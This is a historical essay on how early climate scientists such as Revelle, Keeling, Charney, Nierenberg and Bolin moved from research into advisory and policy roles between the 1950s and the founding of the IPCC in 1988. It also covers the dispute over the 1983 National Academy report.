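# How early climate scientists moved from research into policy roles

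## Climate research and the people who did it before 1988

In the decades before governments treated carbon dioxide as a problem, a few scientists studied its effect on the climate, and some of them later took up public roles. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist, became the first chairman of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments have used since 1988 to assess climate research. James Hansen, a NASA scientist, testified to the US Senate in the hot summer of 1988. Roger Revelle, an oceanographer in California, had been talking to members of Congress about carbon dioxide since the 1950s. These scientists gained their public roles partly because of their expertise. Drought, a hole in the ozone layer and a change in political mood also raised demand for their advice, and it is not obvious whether these events or their expertise mattered more.

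### The science in brief

Sunlight passes through the air fairly freely and warms the ground, which gives off heat as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide, water vapour and some other gases absorb much of that infrared and re-emit it in all directions, including back down. Air gets colder with height, and the radiation that escapes to space comes, on average, from a level where the temperature is about −19°C, while the surface averages about +14°C. More carbon dioxide makes the air more opaque to infrared, so the escaping radiation starts from higher up, where the air is colder and radiates less. The planet then loses less energy than it takes in and warms until the two balance again. Grassl and Metz reproduce this IPCC account in *Climate change*. The name "greenhouse effect" is imprecise. As scientists noted in the National Academies' *Overview and Recommendations*, part of a 1977 report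 on energy and climate, a real greenhouse keeps its heat mainly because the glass stops warm air from rising away.

The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius worked out in 1896 that warming grows with the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration. In modern notation, ΔT = S × log₂(C/C₀), where C₀ is the starting concentration, C is the new one, and S is the warming from one doubling. Going from 280 to 560 parts per million therefore warms the planet about as much as going from 560 to 1,120. Much of the later scientific argument was about the size of S.

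Two old objections had kept most scientists from taking seriously the idea that carbon dioxide from industry could warm the climate, and by 1957 researchers had answered both. One was that extra carbon dioxide would make no difference because water vapour absorbs in the same part of the spectrum. In *Carbon Dioxide and the Climate* (American Scientist, 1956), the physicist Gilbert Plass replied that this objection rested on crude early calculations, and that detailed spectra showed the two gases acting largely independently. The other objection was that the oceans would quickly absorb whatever industry emitted. Revelle found that the chemistry of seawater prevents this, as the historian Spencer Weart describes in *Roger Revelle's Discovery* (American Institute of Physics). But in *Carbon dioxide exchange between atmosphere and ocean* (1957), Revelle and Suess thought that the increase in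 atmospheric carbon dioxide so far was small and that existing data were too poor to measure it, though it might become significant if fuel burning kept growing exponentially.

Charles David Keeling, a young geochemist whom Revelle had hired, supplied the measurements. He published the first clear evidence of a rise in carbon dioxide in 1960, and by 1979 his record covered two decades. The effects of the rise were much less certain. In the early 1960s, estimates of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide ranged from under 2°C to nearly 10°C, depending on how the author handled clouds and water vapour. The first computer models of the whole atmosphere, as Grassl and Metz explain, treated the ocean as a layer a few tens of metres deep and so warmed up far too fast. Clouds were even harder to model, because high ones tend to warm the planet and low ones to cool it. Some scientists also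 expected particle pollution to cool the Earth by more than carbon dioxide warmed it, and experts who met in Stockholm in 1971 could not settle the question. In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney judged the risk of warming to be real. Keeling, in *Influence of Mauna Loa* (1978), thought raised concentrations would probably persist for at least a thousand years, but added that nobody could yet say how much of the gas would stay in the air.

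By 1985 the case was much stronger. Ice cores showed that carbon dioxide had fallen sharply during past ice ages, and measured global temperatures were rising. New calculations suggested that methane and other trace gases could together warm the planet about as much as carbon dioxide. As a result, the effects of a doubling of carbon dioxide, previously expected in a century, were now expected within the lifetimes of the scientists who discussed the calculations at a meeting that year in Villach, Austria.

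### A small and scattered field

Climate change research was a small field in 1975 by any definition. Weart's *International Cooperation* (2026), an essay for the American Institute of Physics, estimates that about 75 scientific papers on any aspect of climate change were published worldwide that year. Weart read the figure off a graph by the researcher Gerald Stanhill, so it is approximate, but it fits Stanhill's other numbers. Stanhill's *The growth of climate change science* (2001) counted 7,000 abstracts in all, with the total doubling every 11 years. That implies about 440 new papers a year around 2000 and about 110 a year two doublings earlier, in the late 1970s. Both figures are Stanhill's, so this checks only that they agree with each other. Haunschild, Bornmann and Marx later found 222,060 papers for 1980 to 2014, but they used a broader definition, so the two counts are not directly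 comparable.

According to Weart's *Climate Science as a Profession* (2025), it would have been hard in the mid-1970s to find a hundred able scientists who worked consistently on climate change. Those who called themselves climatologists had mostly compiled averages and extremes for farmers and dam builders, on the assumption that climate did not change. The important findings tended to come from people whose main work was in other fields. Plass was an infrared physicist, and Guy Callendar, who in 1938 linked carbon dioxide to the warming already measured, was an engineer working in his spare time. Universities had no departments of climate change, and the first journal devoted to it, *Climatic Change*, appeared only in 1977. Its founding editor, Stephen Schneider, said he took the job to spite his institute's director, who had warned him that interdisciplinary work would harm his career.

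The field was so small that a few senior people could know everybody and hand out money on their own judgement. Weart's *Money for Keeling* (2024) describes one case. Harry Wexler, who ran research at the US Weather Bureau, and Revelle already had Keeling in mind when funds for measuring carbon dioxide became available in 1956. When those funds ran low two years later, Hans Suess asked Revelle, his colleague, to move about ten thousand dollars from Suess's own project to Keeling's. By the 1980s peer review and committees had largely replaced this patronage, because there were too many researchers for anyone to know them all.

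### Who paid

In the first half of the twentieth century, almost nobody paid for research on climate change as such. After 1945 the American armed forces did, mostly without meaning to. According to Weart's *Government* (2026), the Office of Naval Research supported studies of deep ocean currents because naval officers worried about where to dump radioactive waste, and studies of infrared because heat-seeking missiles depended on it. Plass wrote up his greenhouse results in the evenings while working on weapons problems at Lockheed.

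Civilian funding for research grew after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957. By 1959 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research, had more than ten times its original budget, and during the 1960s it took over much of the research the military had supported. Very little of this money went to research on climate change. In the mid-1960s US agencies together spent about $50 million a year on meteorological research, of which a few per cent, perhaps one or two million dollars, went to climate change. Federal spending on climate research as a whole was still below $20 million in 1974.

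Keeling's carbon dioxide measurements relied on this kind of insecure funding. His first sponsors included a smog foundation set up by car and oil companies, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which was interested in isotopes. NOAA's *carbon monitoring*, a fact sheet from the agency that absorbed the Weather Bureau, dates the Bureau's support to 1957 and describes a record that continues today. The fact sheet is fair but doesn't show how close the work came to stopping. UC San Diego Library, which holds Keeling's papers, records that budget cuts interrupted his NSF support in 1964, and his graph has a gap for that spring. In the late 1970s the US Department of Energy built up the nearest thing the country had to a central programme on carbon dioxide. The American Institute of Physics exhibit *Climate Change in the 1970s* covers the programme's growth and decline between 1975 and 1981.

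It was hard to make a living in climate research in 1960, so probably no one chose the field as a way into government.

### Weather services, scientific unions and the UN

These scientists did have international organisations that already worked with governments. In 1951, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency of national weather services, replaced an older association of weather-service directors that had no official status and that governments often ignored. The International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU) was a non-governmental body of academies and scientific unions, mostly academic in outlook. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) came out of a 1972 UN conference in Stockholm, and the Egyptian biologist Mostafa Tolba led it in the 1980s.

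The International Science Council, ICSU's successor, calls ICSU's part in climate science crucial. It is describing its own past, and several of its sentences match Weart's word for word, so the two accounts are not independent. Still, there is little reason to doubt at least the order of events in either account.

Meteorologists had to deal with governments because forecasters need readings from countries upwind, and in most countries state employees take those readings. At Potsdam in 1945, President Truman pressed Stalin for Siberian weather data to help plan the invasion of Japan. Presidents and senior diplomats did not usually bother with such details, so the experts wrote much of the agenda themselves. When President Kennedy proposed international cooperation on weather prediction at the UN in 1961, the WMO's "task force" consisted of Wexler and one Soviet colleague, Victor Bugaev. They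 quickly organised the World Weather Watch, a global system for exchanging observations.

Climate scientists had poor access to government at home. The junior officials they knew had little say in their own governments, Weart writes, but officials involved in UN work were more sympathetic. Robert White moved easily between national and international work. He headed the US Weather Bureau and then NOAA, represented the United States at the WMO, and used commitments from each side to get the other to act.

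Climate ranked well below forecasting within the WMO, and GARP, the large research programme that the WMO and ICSU began in 1967, also focused mainly on weather. International scientific bodies avoided giving policy advice because a partisan statement could end the cooperation they depended on. When journalists asked a leader of one ICSU study what governments should do about it, he said they should read the report and, when asked what they should do next, that they should read it again.

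### From the Geophysical Year to the climate convention

| Year | What happened | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | International Geophysical Year; Keeling starts measuring carbon dioxide in Hawaii and Antarctica | Scientists from 67 countries, with government money |
| 1960 | Keeling publishes evidence that carbon dioxide is rising | A single researcher |
| 1965 | Science advisers warn President Johnson of possible "marked changes in climate" | US scientists |
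| 1967 | Global Atmospheric Research Programme (GARP) | WMO and ICSU |
| 1972 | Stockholm conference on the human environment, which leads to UNEP | Governments |
| 1976 | First US congressional hearings with climate change as their main subject | US Congress |
| 1979 | First World Climate Conference, Geneva; World Climate Programme | WMO and ICSU, with over 300 experts |
| 1985 | Villach meeting on greenhouse gases; Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | Scientists at Villach, governments at Vienna |
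| 1986 | Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, a small expert panel | UNEP, WMO and ICSU |
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol restricts ozone-damaging chemicals | Governments |
| 1988 | Hansen's Senate testimony; Toronto conference calls for emission cuts; IPCC | Scientists, then WMO and UNEP with their member governments |
| 1990 | First IPCC report; second World Climate Conference | Scientists and governments |
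| 1992 | UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, Rio de Janeiro | Governments |

### When climate became a political issue

Climate change became a political issue in the 1950s, the 1970s or the 1980s, depending on what "political" means. Politicians had heard of the problem by the 1950s, when Revelle told a congressional committee that rising carbon dioxide might bring severe climate shocks within a century. Legislators were working on it by the mid-1970s. Congress held hearings in 1976 after droughts and high food prices, and its members introduced six climate-related bills in 1977 and six more in 1978, when a national climate act passed. No leader of a major country took a firm position until September 1988, when Margaret Thatcher did so in a speech.

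The New York Times' *Losing Earth* (2019) presents climate in the 1980s as a cause almost nobody opposed, and names Republican senators and George H.W. Bush among those calling for action. Weart describes more party conflict. In 1981 the new Reagan administration moved to end the Department of Energy's work on carbon dioxide, and Representative Albert Gore held a hearing at which Revelle and Schneider testified. The publicity embarrassed the administration into keeping the measurements going, though the rest of the programme ended. Both accounts can be true, because the 1981 fight was over a research budget and not over limits on coal and oil. According to Weart, opposition to such limits became compulsory for Republican politicians only in the early twenty-first century.

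The most useful dividing line for studying careers is 1988, because from then on governments needed climate scientists for regular work on IPCC reports and in treaty talks, not just for an occasional hearing. Among scientists who started before 1988, the starting date still matters. Someone who started in 1977 joined a field that already had bills before Congress and a fast-growing budget at the Department of Energy, so their later success is weaker evidence of what early expertise can do by itself than the success of someone who started in 1960.

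"Influence" is a slippery word too, and it helps to separate what a scientist brought from what happened around them, and attention from results.

- *Prior expertise* is the knowledge, publications and professional reputation that a person had before climate became a political issue. Example: Keeling's skill at measuring carbon dioxide, which nobody could match in 1960.
- *Later events* are happenings outside the researcher's control that raised demand for advice. Example: the droughts that came before the 1976 hearings.
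- *Standing* means being known to and trusted by the people who choose advisers, chairs and witnesses. Example: Wexler and Revelle thought of Keeling as soon as there was money to spend.
- *Agenda influence* means getting governments or the public to take up an issue, whether or not policy then changes. Example: the scientists at Toronto in 1988 helped to get national leaders to notice greenhouse gases.
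- *Outcome influence* means changing what governments decide or what is emitted. Example: Revelle and Schneider had a little of it in 1981, when their testimony helped to save the carbon dioxide measurements.

The last two can be far apart. The Toronto scientists called for emissions to fall to 20% below the 1988 level by 2005, but by then emissions had risen by more than a third. Expertise does not guarantee standing either. Keeling knew more about measuring carbon dioxide than anyone else, but some of the officials who paid for the work would have preferred to continue it without him because they found him so demanding.

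## Expert reports to the US government, 1957 to 1983

Roger Revelle, who ran the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, had the standing with Washington officials that Keeling lacked. He told officials and journalists about his findings on seawater and carbon dioxide before he published them. Weart, in his history for the American Institute of Physics, gives Revelle most of the credit for what Congress and the agencies knew about the risk by the end of the 1950s.

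Between 1957 and 1983, American scientists wrote a series of reports for their government without an event like the discovery of the ozone hole or the hot summer of 1988 to draw attention to their work. These years are therefore a fair test of what expertise can do mostly by itself. The test is imperfect because droughts in the early 1970s and the energy crisis later in the decade also made politicians listen, but before 1970 little except the science drew attention to carbon dioxide.

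### Revelle in Washington

When Revelle testified to Congress in the 1950s, he mainly wanted more money for geophysics in general, as part of the campaign for the International Geophysical Year. Carbon dioxide was one of the subjects he raised. The campaign succeeded, and a little of the money went to Keeling's measurements. In 1957 an academy committee advising the Weather Bureau borrowed Revelle's favourite image of humanity carrying out a huge scientific experiment by burning fossil fuels.

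From 1961 to 1963 Revelle was science adviser to Stewart Udall, the Secretary of the Interior. In 1965 he led a subpanel on carbon dioxide, which included Keeling, for the President's Science Advisory Committee. Its findings went to President Johnson as an appendix to a long report on pollution. The subpanel called carbon dioxide a possibly dangerous pollutant and warned that no local or even national effort could control the resulting changes in climate. The remedy it discussed was to scatter reflective particles over the oceans, and it did not suggest burning less fuel.

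The appendix put carbon dioxide on the president's agenda, but below many problems that seemed more urgent. In 1966 the National Academy of Sciences, responding to a separate government request, saw no cause for dire warnings and recommended more research. Both groups of experts noticed that no federal agency was responsible for the climate, so nobody had the job of acting on their reports. In 1969 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an adviser to President Nixon, warned in a memo that the sea might rise ten feet, which would mean "Goodbye New York". He thought the administration ought to get involved. Even then, the only obvious next step was a large research programme.

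Revelle influenced the government's agenda in these years but had hardly any effect on policy outcomes. It is hard to blame him for that, because in the 1960s most scientists also saw global warming as one interesting question among many that might not matter for decades.

In 1977 Revelle chaired the academy's study of energy and climate. The panel thought that heavy use of fossil fuels could eventually warm the world by about 6°C, and the New York Times covered the study on its front page under a headline about the dangers of coal. The panel called for "a lively sense of urgency" in research. It also suggested, without much emphasis, that the world might one day have to burn less fossil fuel, but did not recommend any change in energy policy.

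### Research money and energy policy

Even if these scientists did not change energy policy, they may at least have gained research funding. The political scientists Hart and Victor examined this in *Scientific Elites and the Making of US Policy for Climate Change Research* (1993), which covers 1957 to the aftermath of the 1972 Stockholm conference. They studied how senior scientists in two areas, carbon cycle research and computer modelling of the atmosphere, sought government support.

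These scientists tried three approaches. They defended their right to run their own research. In the 1960s they also presented climate research as a branch of weather modification, which then mostly meant rainmaking and interested the armed forces. This was a sensible place to look for money because by the early 1970s the National Science Foundation was spending almost as much on weather modification as on all its other atmospheric science. Then, as the environmental movement grew, they presented climate as an environmental problem. Carroll Wilson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology organised two influential studies of this kind in 1970 and 1971.

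Hart and Victor conclude that the scientists changed strategy mainly because of events in politics and policy rather than new findings. They use the political scientist John Kingdon's idea of a policy window, a short period in which a problem, a proposal and political interest coincide. In *The Emergence of Climate Change as a Global Problem*, Allan concludes from their paper that scientific developments alone do not win political attention, and that people who use a policy window often rely on knowledge that scientists have had for years. That fits Revelle, who was still making much the same argument in 1977 as in 1957.

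Hart's *Strategies of Research Policy Advocacy* concludes that none of the scientists' strategies was particularly successful. Budget figures mostly support this conclusion. Federal money for meteorological research rose sixfold in real terms between 1958 and 1967, but this was part of the general boom in research funding after Sputnik, and little of it went to climate change. Funding then barely kept ahead of inflation for two decades. In 1975 an academy committee asked the government to double its small budget for climate research, and to double it again by 1980. Administration staff began drafting a national climate act in 1974, but Congress did not pass it until 1978.

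Some gains lasted. The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), which Congress set up in 1960, had a budget line for climate modelling from the start, so modellers did not have to justify their computers every year. Scientists seem to have had more influence over how research money was divided than over the total.

Elite scientists shaped research budgets more than they shaped energy policy. Hart and Victor's study can't establish this alone, because it is about research policy and ends before carbon dioxide became an issue in energy policy. The comparison is also flawed, because scientific panels constantly asked for research money but almost never asked for a change in energy policy, so their failure to get one is weak evidence about their power. A better test came in 1979, when a few scientists objected to a particular energy programme.

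### Synthetic fuels, the JASON report and the Charney report

In July 1979 President Carter proposed spending $88 billion to make liquid fuel from American coal and shale, so that the country would depend less on Middle Eastern oil. These synthetic fuels would release more carbon dioxide than the country's existing fuels. The ecologist George Woodwell complained to the Department of Energy about its view that the programme was harmless because it would add only about 1% to world emissions in 1990.

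The most effective objector was Gordon MacDonald, a geophysicist who had served on Nixon's Council on Environmental Quality. He was also the lead author of a 1979 report on carbon dioxide by JASON, a group of scientists, many of them physicists, who met every year, usually to work on defence problems. Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel (2010) give the fullest account of this report in *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy*. They have a stake in the story because Nicolas Nierenberg's father, William, co-wrote the JASON report and chaired the academy's 1983 study. They say that nobody commissioned the JASON work, and that it began after several members became interested in climate and held a two-day meeting at NCAR in 1977.

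MacDonald's JASON group built a simple climate model and found that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 2 to 3°C, with about 10°C at the poles and 0.7°C at the equator. Climate specialists thought the model was too crude and that the physicists were intruding on their field. The group itself advised against far-reaching action for the time being because the uncertainties were too large.

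Writing under his own name in the Washington Post in 1979, MacDonald went further and argued that subsidising synthetic fuels would be a mistake. According to Nierenberg and colleagues, Senator Abraham Ribicoff, whom the West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt had recently warned about carbon dioxide, noticed the article and asked the president of the academy for guidance. Robert White, who by then chaired the National Research Council, the academy's working arm, contacted Jule Charney directly. The historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell, in *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss* (2008), instead trace both the JASON and the Charney studies to requests from the executive branch. The two accounts are partly compatible, since several people in Washington wanted answers that summer, but they differ on how much MacDonald's article mattered.

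Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had little time, so he limited the study to how well anyone could estimate the effect of more carbon dioxide on the climate. He assembled a panel of nine scientists, including himself and Bert Bolin. They reviewed existing models, mainly from the groups of Syukuro Manabe and James Hansen. They also looked for physical effects that the modellers might have missed and that could make the warming negligible, but found none. The more realistic models gave between 2 and 3.5°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. The panel widened this to 3°C, plus or minus 1.5°C, to allow for errors that the models might share. It added that the oceans could delay the warming by several decades.

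Allan calls the Charney report the first clear statement of climate change as a policy problem, which is a little generous, since Charney's panel proposed no policy and said that it could not yet project the social and economic consequences. The foreword came closest to a call for action. In it, the meteorologist Verner Suomi warned that a "wait-and-see policy" might mean waiting until it was too late. Members of the academy's Climate Research Board, which Suomi chaired, complained about "hurried and irregular procedures" and about readers who took the report for the board's official position.

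Officials found it hard to care about problems that were decades away. One scientist recalled telling an official about a 1979 report on warming and explaining that problems might develop in fifty years. The official replied, "Get back to me in forty-nine."

In June 1980 Carter signed the Energy Security Act, which set up a corporation to produce synthetic fuel, with a goal of two million barrels a day by 1992. The act also ordered the academy to study the effects of carbon dioxide from the programme and from other sources, so Congress approved the fuels before it had the study's findings. That spring, when the Council on Environmental Quality drafted a report on carbon dioxide, Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, told its chairman that it was "a serious disservice to the public" to cause widespread concern about such speculative hazards. The council published a revised version in January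 1981.

MacDonald and Woodwell therefore got a study but failed to change the policy. The carbon-heavy synthetic fuels programme that scientists had opposed collapsed within a few years, but cheaper oil explains that better than anything the scientists had written.

### Two reports in one week

The academy gave the study that Congress had ordered to a committee under William Nierenberg. He was a nuclear physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, succeeded Revelle as director of Scripps in 1965, and advised both Republican and Democratic administrations. Congress wanted the study to cover economic and social effects as well as the science, so the committee included two economists, Thomas Schelling of Harvard and William Nordhaus of Yale. In the spring of 1980, Schelling had led a group that included Revelle, Woodwell and Nierenberg in a short study for the academy. The group concluded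 that it could learn about the problem faster than the problem would develop.

The White House science office supplied an initial $250,000, and then the money stopped for most of a year. Nierenberg lobbied for the rest, and the Reagan administration released it in June 1981. The committee then divided the subject among its members. Nordhaus, working with Gary Yohe, replaced the usual assumption that fuel use would grow at a constant rate with a model that combined low, medium and high values for population, economic growth and other factors. He found that emissions would probably grow more slowly than earlier forecasts implied. Revelle ran a workshop on sea level, where the experts thought it highly unlikely that the West Antarctic ice could disappear in less than 200 years. Paul Waggoner expected little harm to American farming in the foreseeable future, except perhaps from a shortage of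 irrigation water.

The academy published the result, *Changing Climate*, in October 1983. Two days earlier the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had released its own report, *Can We Delay a Greenhouse Warming?*, by Stephen Seidel and Dale Keyes of its policy staff.

| | Academy, *Changing Climate* | EPA, *Can We Delay a Greenhouse Warming?* |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 600 parts per million around 2070, in the average case | Twice the pre-industrial level by 2060 |
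| Warming | 1.5 to 4.5°C for a doubling, with the lower end more likely | About 2°C by 2040 and over 5°C by 2100 |
| Sea level | Up about 70 cm in 100 years | Up 48 to 380 cm by 2100 |
| Energy policy | No change in the near term | No ban on coal, because it was not feasible |
| Advice | Research, including on alternative fuels; consider controlling other greenhouse gases first | Research on adapting to warming and on the sensitivity of the climate |

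Nierenberg and colleagues describe the EPA's forecasts as much higher on every measure. The gap for carbon dioxide looks fairly small, since the two dates for a doubling are ten years apart, although the two groups may not have meant exactly the same level by a doubling. The differences in temperature and sea level are much larger. Nierenberg and colleagues also point out that the academy's projections were closer to what the IPCC reported in 2007.

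Neither Nierenberg's committee nor Seidel and Keyes recommended cutting fossil fuel use in the near term. Most of the committee thought there was time to learn more and develop better options. Seidel and Keyes calculated that even a complete ban on coal and shale oil from 2000 would reduce the warming only from about 5°C to 3.5°C, and judged that no government could impose such a ban. An official in 1983 could use either view to justify doing nothing.

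The Reagan administration chose the academy's version and used it to argue that the EPA had exaggerated, and energy policy did not change. The administration's argument had some scientific support. Joseph Smagorinsky, who wrote the academy's chapter on climate models, said publicly that the EPA had been "hell-bent on coming up with spectacular numbers".

### Did Nierenberg tone the report down?

Oreskes, Conway and Shindell think *Changing Climate* was milder than the science justified and that Nierenberg was responsible. They say scientists were moving towards a consensus for action by 1980. In their account, Nierenberg, a political conservative who believed people would adapt, used the economists' arguments to play down the concerns of the physical scientists on his committee, and wrote a summary that did not reflect the scientists' chapters.

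Nicolas Nierenberg and colleagues answer mostly from the committee's minutes and letters, and they have the stronger case on several points of fact. Suomi picked William Nierenberg as chairman in the autumn of 1979, a year before Reagan's election, and the academy's board formally appointed him two months before the election. Both decisions came before he joined Reagan's transition team, which Oreskes and her co-authors suggest made him a natural choice. The committee took up economic questions because Congress had asked for them, not because he wanted to dilute the science. Jesse Ausubel, a member of the committee's staff, wrote the ninety-page synthesis, and William Nierenberg edited it.

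The sharpest disagreement is about a technical sentence in the summary, which put the likely warming at the lower end of the range from 1.5 to 4.5°C. Oreskes and her co-authors say that Nierenberg inserted this without evidence. His defenders trace it to a chapter by a panel under Gunter Weller, which had compared past temperatures with past carbon dioxide. The panel's argument used the logarithmic formula. In the early 1980s the air held about 340 parts per million of carbon dioxide. If it held 300 before industrialization, the rise so far was 0.18 of a doubling. If it held only 265, as one committee member estimated, the rise was 0.36 of a doubling. In that case, twice the rise had produced the same observed warming, so each doubling must warm the planet half as much. Weller's panel concluded that the sensitivity had to be below about 3°C if the starting level was well under 300 and nothing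 else had interfered. This assumes a lot, since the oceans might have been delaying some of the warming, as Charney's panel had said they could, but the argument was in the report and Nierenberg did not invent it.

Nierenberg's defenders are less convincing about whether all the committee's members agreed. They quote the preface, in which the members "wholeheartedly" endorse the general conclusions, but Nierenberg wrote it. They also quote John Perry, the committee's executive secretary, who remembered no objections and doubted that people of such calibre could be cowed, but he was writing 24 years later about a report he had helped to produce. The outside reviews are better evidence. All but two of the sixteen invited reviewers thought the balance about right. One of the two wanted the committee to do more to calm people down. The other, Alvin Weinberg, objected that the whole report gave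 the impression of "let's cool it". But he had spent his career on nuclear power, and he also wanted the report to include a prominent paragraph in favour of it. Nierenberg's defenders could not find the draft that the reviewers read or the committee's replies, so they can't show how much the reviewers' criticism changed the text.

The charge that Nierenberg defied a consensus for action looks weak. By 1980 most of these scientists agreed that carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet, but they disagreed about how bad this would be and what to do about it, and none of the major panels had called for cuts. The summary also expressed some alarm, using the words "deeply concerned" and warning that "We may get into trouble in ways that we have barely imagined." The effect of a different chairman is harder to judge. I suspect one could have produced a somewhat more urgent report by stressing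 different points in the summary, but it would still have included Revelle's and Nordhaus's chapters.

### Similar credentials, opposite advice

Nierenberg's later career makes the suspicion easier to understand. In 1984 he founded the George C. Marshall Institute with Robert Jastrow and Frederick Seitz, a former president of the academy. In 1989 the three men published a report through the institute that played down the danger from carbon dioxide and pointed to the Sun as a cause of past warming. This does not prove that Nierenberg held the same views in 1983 or imposed them on his committee, but by the end of the decade he clearly disagreed with many of the scientists he had worked with.

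These men had all held senior posts in science or government, and their credentials would have qualified any of them as a Senate witness. Jastrow was the founding director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York and ran it until 1981, when Hansen succeeded him and soon afterwards lost promised funding from the Department of Energy. Fred Singer, an atmospheric physicist who became one of the best-known opponents of action on climate, had directed the government's weather satellite service in the early 1960s and later held a senior post at the EPA. Nierenberg had directed the same laboratory as Revelle, where he steadily supported Keeling's struggle to keep the carbon dioxide measurements going.

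Expertise got these people a hearing, but it did not determine what they said. It is also unclear how many minds the dissenters changed, because people who already expect a policy to be expensive need little persuading to doubt the science behind it. According to Allan's summary of a policy history by Alan Hecht and Dennis Tirpak, the first Bush administration's chief of staff, John Sununu, and two senior economic officials relied on in-house economic analyses and remained unconvinced that the evidence justified the cost of cutting emissions.

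## Bert Bolin and the route through international research programmes

Bert Bolin, who sat on Charney's panel in 1979, had steadier influence than the American scientists who wrote reports for Washington and could only hope that officials would read them and agree. From the 1960s he ran committees in which weather and climate scientists from many countries planned their research together, and in 1988 he became the first chairman of the IPCC. His knowledge, his contacts and his record of running committees all helped him. These are hard to separate because every job added to all three, but he acquired them at different times.

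### Forecasting by computer

In 1942, Bolin's father, a schoolteacher with a keen interest in weather, took him to the headquarters of the Swedish weather service to discuss his prospects with its deputy director (Rodhe, *Bert Bolin (1925–2007)*, 2013). Henning Rodhe was Bolin's student and later his colleague and friend, so he knows the dates well and writes generously about Bolin's character.

During military service in Stockholm in 1947, Bolin met Carl-Gustaf Rossby, a Swedish meteorologist who had just returned after more than twenty years in the United States. Rossby had founded leading meteorology departments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Chicago. He then built an institute in Stockholm that relied on visitors from abroad, and he took Bolin on as a research student.

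In 1950 Bolin went to America for a year. According to Sörlin and Paglia's *Stockholm* (2024), he went first to Chicago and then spent six months in Princeton, where Charney's group was learning to forecast the weather by calculation. The method starts from measurements of the air's current state. A computer uses the laws of physics to calculate how winds and pressure will change over a short interval, then repeats the calculation from each new result until it reaches the next day. The Princeton computer was not ready, so the group ran its tests on ENIAC, an early electronic computer at a military base in Maryland.

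The Swedes had their own computer by 1953, and Bolin supervised much of the daily forecasting work because Rossby was often abroad. That autumn, military couriers brought air force weather maps to the computer. It ran through the night, and the couriers took the results back early in the morning. The Americans did not produce forecasts like these until July 1955.

When Bolin received his doctorate in 1956, he was an expert on the most advanced work in meteorology but not yet on climate. The people he had met may have mattered more to his later career than his technical training. The catalogue entry for the American Institute of Physics' *Oral history interview with Bert Bolin* (2001) lists Charney, Joseph Smagorinsky and several other pioneers of computer forecasting among the interview's subjects. Charney later started the discussions that led to GARP.

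### Carbon dioxide and an early inheritance

Soon after Bolin finished his doctorate, Rossby advised him to take up atmospheric chemistry, including how carbon moves between the air, the sea and living things. Rossby had been following Callendar's work on warming and, much as Revelle did, described burning fossil fuels as an experiment on a planetary scale.

Bolin learned the subject quickly. In April 1959 he told a meeting of the US National Academy of Sciences that within forty years the air might contain 25 to 30% more carbon dioxide than before people began burning fuels. The New York Times reported the forecast in a story quoted in an abstract for the American Meteorological Society's *Presidential History Symposium*. He and his colleague Erik Eriksson published their estimate the same year, before Keeling had shown that the gas was increasing. The actual increase by 2000 was a little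 over 30%, assuming a starting level of 280 parts per million.

Bolin knew about carbon dioxide when very few others did, and he had not learned about it to meet any political demand. His position owed more to chance. Rossby died of a heart attack in August 1957, aged 58. Bolin, who was 32 and had held his doctorate for only a year, took over the institute and the Swedish committee for the International Geophysical Year. In 1958 he became editor-in-chief of *Tellus*, the journal Rossby had founded, and in 1961 the university gave him its first permanent chair in meteorology.

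This inheritance was unusually useful. The Swedish government paid for leading foreign scientists to visit the institute, and *Tellus* published work by Plass, Revelle and Keeling. Keeling spent 1961–62 in Stockholm, and he and Bolin wrote three papers together over the next few years. The field was so small that an editor with money for visitors could soon meet most of its important figures. If Rossby had lived to seventy, he would probably have been the obvious Swede to lead an international programme, with Bolin as his deputy.

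### GARP as a training ground

Charney proposed an international research effort on the atmosphere in 1962. ICSU formed a Committee on Atmospheric Sciences in 1964 to develop the idea, with Bolin as its first chairman, according to Stockholm University's *Bert Bolin*. Between 1965 and 1967 he spent almost two years in Paris as scientific director of the European Space Research Organisation, where he coordinated scientists' requirements for the first European satellites. In 1967 he helped to organise the planning conference near Stockholm where GARP effectively began. Later that year he became the first chairman of its Joint Organising Committee.

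According to Weart's history for the American Institute of Physics, an international committee of scientists set GARP's policy, with a small full-time staff in Geneva. Panels of specialists designed individual projects, boards of government representatives arranged the funding, and each country had its own panel to guide its contribution. Bolin had to get agreement from people he did not employ, who came from countries that distrusted one another and from branches of geophysics that lacked a common language.

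The largest projects took place after Bolin stepped down in 1971. In the summer of 1974, twenty nations used a dozen aircraft and 40 ships to study how clouds carry heat and moisture up from the tropical Atlantic. About 140 nations took part in a year of worldwide observations in 1978–79. Researchers then needed several years to convert the readings into standard values on a uniform grid, which climate modellers used to check their models against the real atmosphere.

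This was good practice for the IPCC, where the scientists were volunteers, governments were involved, and the chairman had no power to give orders, too. GARP was an easier place to learn, though, because every government wanted better weather forecasts and no industry stood to lose much from them.

### Science or skill with people

Weart says that Bolin got the GARP job less for his science than for his exceptional skill in communicating with people and inspiring them. Weart's evidence is thin, consisting mainly of a description of Bolin as "a brilliant and honest scientist, who listened to and respected diverse views" by Robert Watson, a colleague who succeeded him as chairman of the IPCC. Watson wrote this in a 2008 obituary, about forty years after the appointment, and he mentioned the science first.

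Rodhe gives five reasons for Bolin's influence. The first is a solid scientific career that earned him other scientists' respect, and the fourth is his diplomatic talent. Rodhe calls Bolin "a very natural choice" for GARP, and the chronology supports this. By 1967 Bolin had spent three years chairing the committee that planned the programme and had just helped to run its founding conference, so ICSU and the WMO were largely keeping him in a job he was already doing.

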